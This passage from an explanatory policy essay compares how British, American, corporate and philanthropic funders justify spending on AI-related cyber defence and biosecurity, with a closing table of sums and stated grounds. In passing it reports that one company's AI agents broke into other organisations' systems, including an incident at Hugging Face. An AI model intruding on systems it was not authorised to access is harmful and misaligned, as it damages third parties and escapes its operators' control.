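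The shutdowns are better evidence about what to buy. Defenders learned of the flaw early, and the disruption came from closing services while staff repaired them, so faster repairs would have shortened it. AI tools are already finding many flaws that need repair. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had used AI to find 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the public sector. WAM reports that two government pilots had helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential ones. The vulnerability centre will find more that need fixing.

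### One defence with three justifications

Ministers' reasons for spending on cyber defence changed during 2026. In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, given in April, Jarvis (2026) blamed ransomware gangs, international criminal groups and hostile states, and said that the number of nationally significant incidents had more than doubled in a year to over 200. He announced £90 million for cyber resilience over three years, according to a UK government (2026) statement. He identified the adversaries by type rather than by name, but his argument began with people who wanted to do harm.

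In May the justification was tied more closely to measured AI capabilities. DSIT's *Government steps up action to strengthen cyber defences* cited AISI's research on Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 to show why businesses should act, and mentioned the same £90 million. By October the main reason given was resilience.

These reasons are compatible, and a minister may sensibly use whichever one will persuade the audience. But like the two hospital plans, they imply different times to stop paying.

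The strongest support for resilience comes from the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review, published a week after the Budget. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) reports that most successful attacks among the review's 337 incidents still used familiar weaknesses, and that the centre saw no case in which AI had made a new class of attack possible. The centre concluded that building resilience means looking "not at our attackers, but at ourselves".

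On that evidence, the split of the new money looks questionable. At the launch of the review, the cyber minister announced £2.4 million to help small businesses get certified for basic protections. The Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre, which both depend on AI, get £130 million. The comparison is a little unfair, because some of the £90 million from April also goes to smaller businesses, and attacks may change quickly now that models such as GPT-6 Astra can break into hardened networks. Still, the problem of outdated computers without backups is already understood, and so is how to fix it.

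Most of the public praise for the package came from people with something to gain. techUK's members sell technology, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) quotes praise from executives at two companies that sell security and backup software. James Mackay, who runs the training company MetaCompliance, told Professional Security that many attacks begin with human error and that training would be vital. They may be right, but their approval is weak evidence that the money will reduce the risk.

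### American requests and appropriations

The United States spends far less on its equivalent of AISI, a federal testing centre called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which gets about $10 million a year. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped "Safety" from its name and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The centre's main justification is therefore the measured ability of AI systems.

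American figures need more care than British ones, because a president's budget request is only a proposal to Congress. Committees then recommend their own figures, and agencies can spend only what Congress enacts. The proposals can differ widely. For the 2026 financial year, the White House asked Congress to cut $491 million from the budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps hospitals, power companies and government offices protect their networks. The White House accused CISA of waste and censorship. A House committee recommended a cut of about $135 million.

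After the Hugging Face incident, there were proposals to reverse the cuts to CISA, but CISA can't hire anyone until the funding is approved. The incident is also an odd reason to restore this money, because CISA's everyday work on outdated and badly protected systems was just as valuable before July 2026, and the original case for the cuts had little to do with the level of danger.

Cyber Command, the part of the American military that fights in computer networks, has asked for a much bigger increase in its AI funding, from $5 million to $138 million, with China as the named threat. This is the clearest example so far of threat-based planning in AI spending. If granted, the $138 million would be nearly 14 times what the testing centre gets in a year, but not all of it would count as defensive spending, because Cyber Command also attacks other countries' networks.

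Planning against China doesn't help much with an American company's own agents, which caused the incident at Hugging Face.

### Companies and philanthropists

OpenAI has committed $1 billion to cyber defence, more than the British government's £415 million. Under the externality argument, it should pay something because its agents have already broken into other organisations' systems. It also has commercial reasons to pay, since defenders who use its models to find and repair flaws may become paying customers. OpenAI could still change its plans, as it did with an earlier pledge of computing power. Even so, its commitment is worth more than the industry letter of August 2026, which pledged no money.

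Arab 48 reports that OpenAI will give Britain's biosecurity lab £100 million of computing resources and credits for free use of its AI models, along with access to advanced models for biological research. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The form of this help matters because the lab can't use credits to pay a virologist or buy a freezer. The credits may also cost the companies much less than £200 million, because running a model on spare chips costs less than customers pay. If the lab builds its methods around the two companies' models, it may find it expensive to switch when the credits run out.

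The credits could still be very useful if the lab needs that much AI. The companies are helping to pay for defences against a danger their own products may increase. A levy would make them do roughly the same, but the government would decide how to spend the money, and the companies couldn't withdraw it.

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, has explained its reasoning more fully than the governments have. It looks for problems that are important, that other funders neglect and that money can help to solve. Importance corresponds roughly to expected loss, and the other two criteria help to judge marginal effectiveness. In a 2016 essay on the risks from advanced AI, Holden Karnofsky, then its head, put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He meant AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. His estimate covers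 only the technology's arrival, so a funder would still have to judge how likely a catastrophe is and whether a grant would prevent one.

Karnofsky also defended "hits-based giving", in which a funder accepts that most grants will fail because a few may succeed enormously. Suppose a funder makes ten grants of £1 million, each with a 10% chance of preventing £50 million of harm. On average one succeeds, so £10 million of spending prevents £50 million of harm. A private funder can take this approach more easily than a finance ministry, which has to explain each failure to taxpayers. The weakness of the approach is that outsiders learn very little from failures. If nine grants fail, the funder may have expected that, or it may be a sign that the tenth will fail too.

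### Comparing the stated reasons

| Money | Sum and status | Main stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | £240 million over four years, planned | Understanding the capabilities and effects of AI systems |
| AISI, 2026 | £120 million more, in the Budget | General resilience, through better knowledge of what AI systems can do |
| British biosecurity | £165 million, in the Budget | General resilience |
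| British cyber defence | £60 million and £70 million, in the Budget | General resilience, after earlier appeals to adversaries and test results |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million, in the Budget | Incidents |
| American testing centre | About $10 million a year | Measured ability |
| Cyber Command's AI work | $138 million, requested | A named adversary, China |
| Coefficient Giving's work on AI | Grants over many years | Probability, combined with neglect and the chance of success |

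Only the philanthropic funder started from an estimate of how likely the risk was. The governments in these cases justified spending hundreds of millions of pounds without one, even though economists regard such an estimate as the natural starting point. Officials may have left it out because they distrust such estimates, or because a number would give critics something definite to attack.

Eight entries from two countries and one foundation can't show which justification raises the most money. Cyber Command's request is larger than the testing centre's budget, but armed forces usually ask for more than standards agencies do, whatever reasons they give. The table also can't show which justification leads to better defences, since most of this money is new and nobody has measured what it achieved. Stated reasons may also differ from real ones. A minister who talks publicly about resilience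 may have been persuaded by a classified report about one hostile state.

The table also leaves out all failed requests. If officials made ten bids that relied on probabilities and the Treasury rejected all of them, none would appear in a Budget, and it would look as though nobody had made such a bid.
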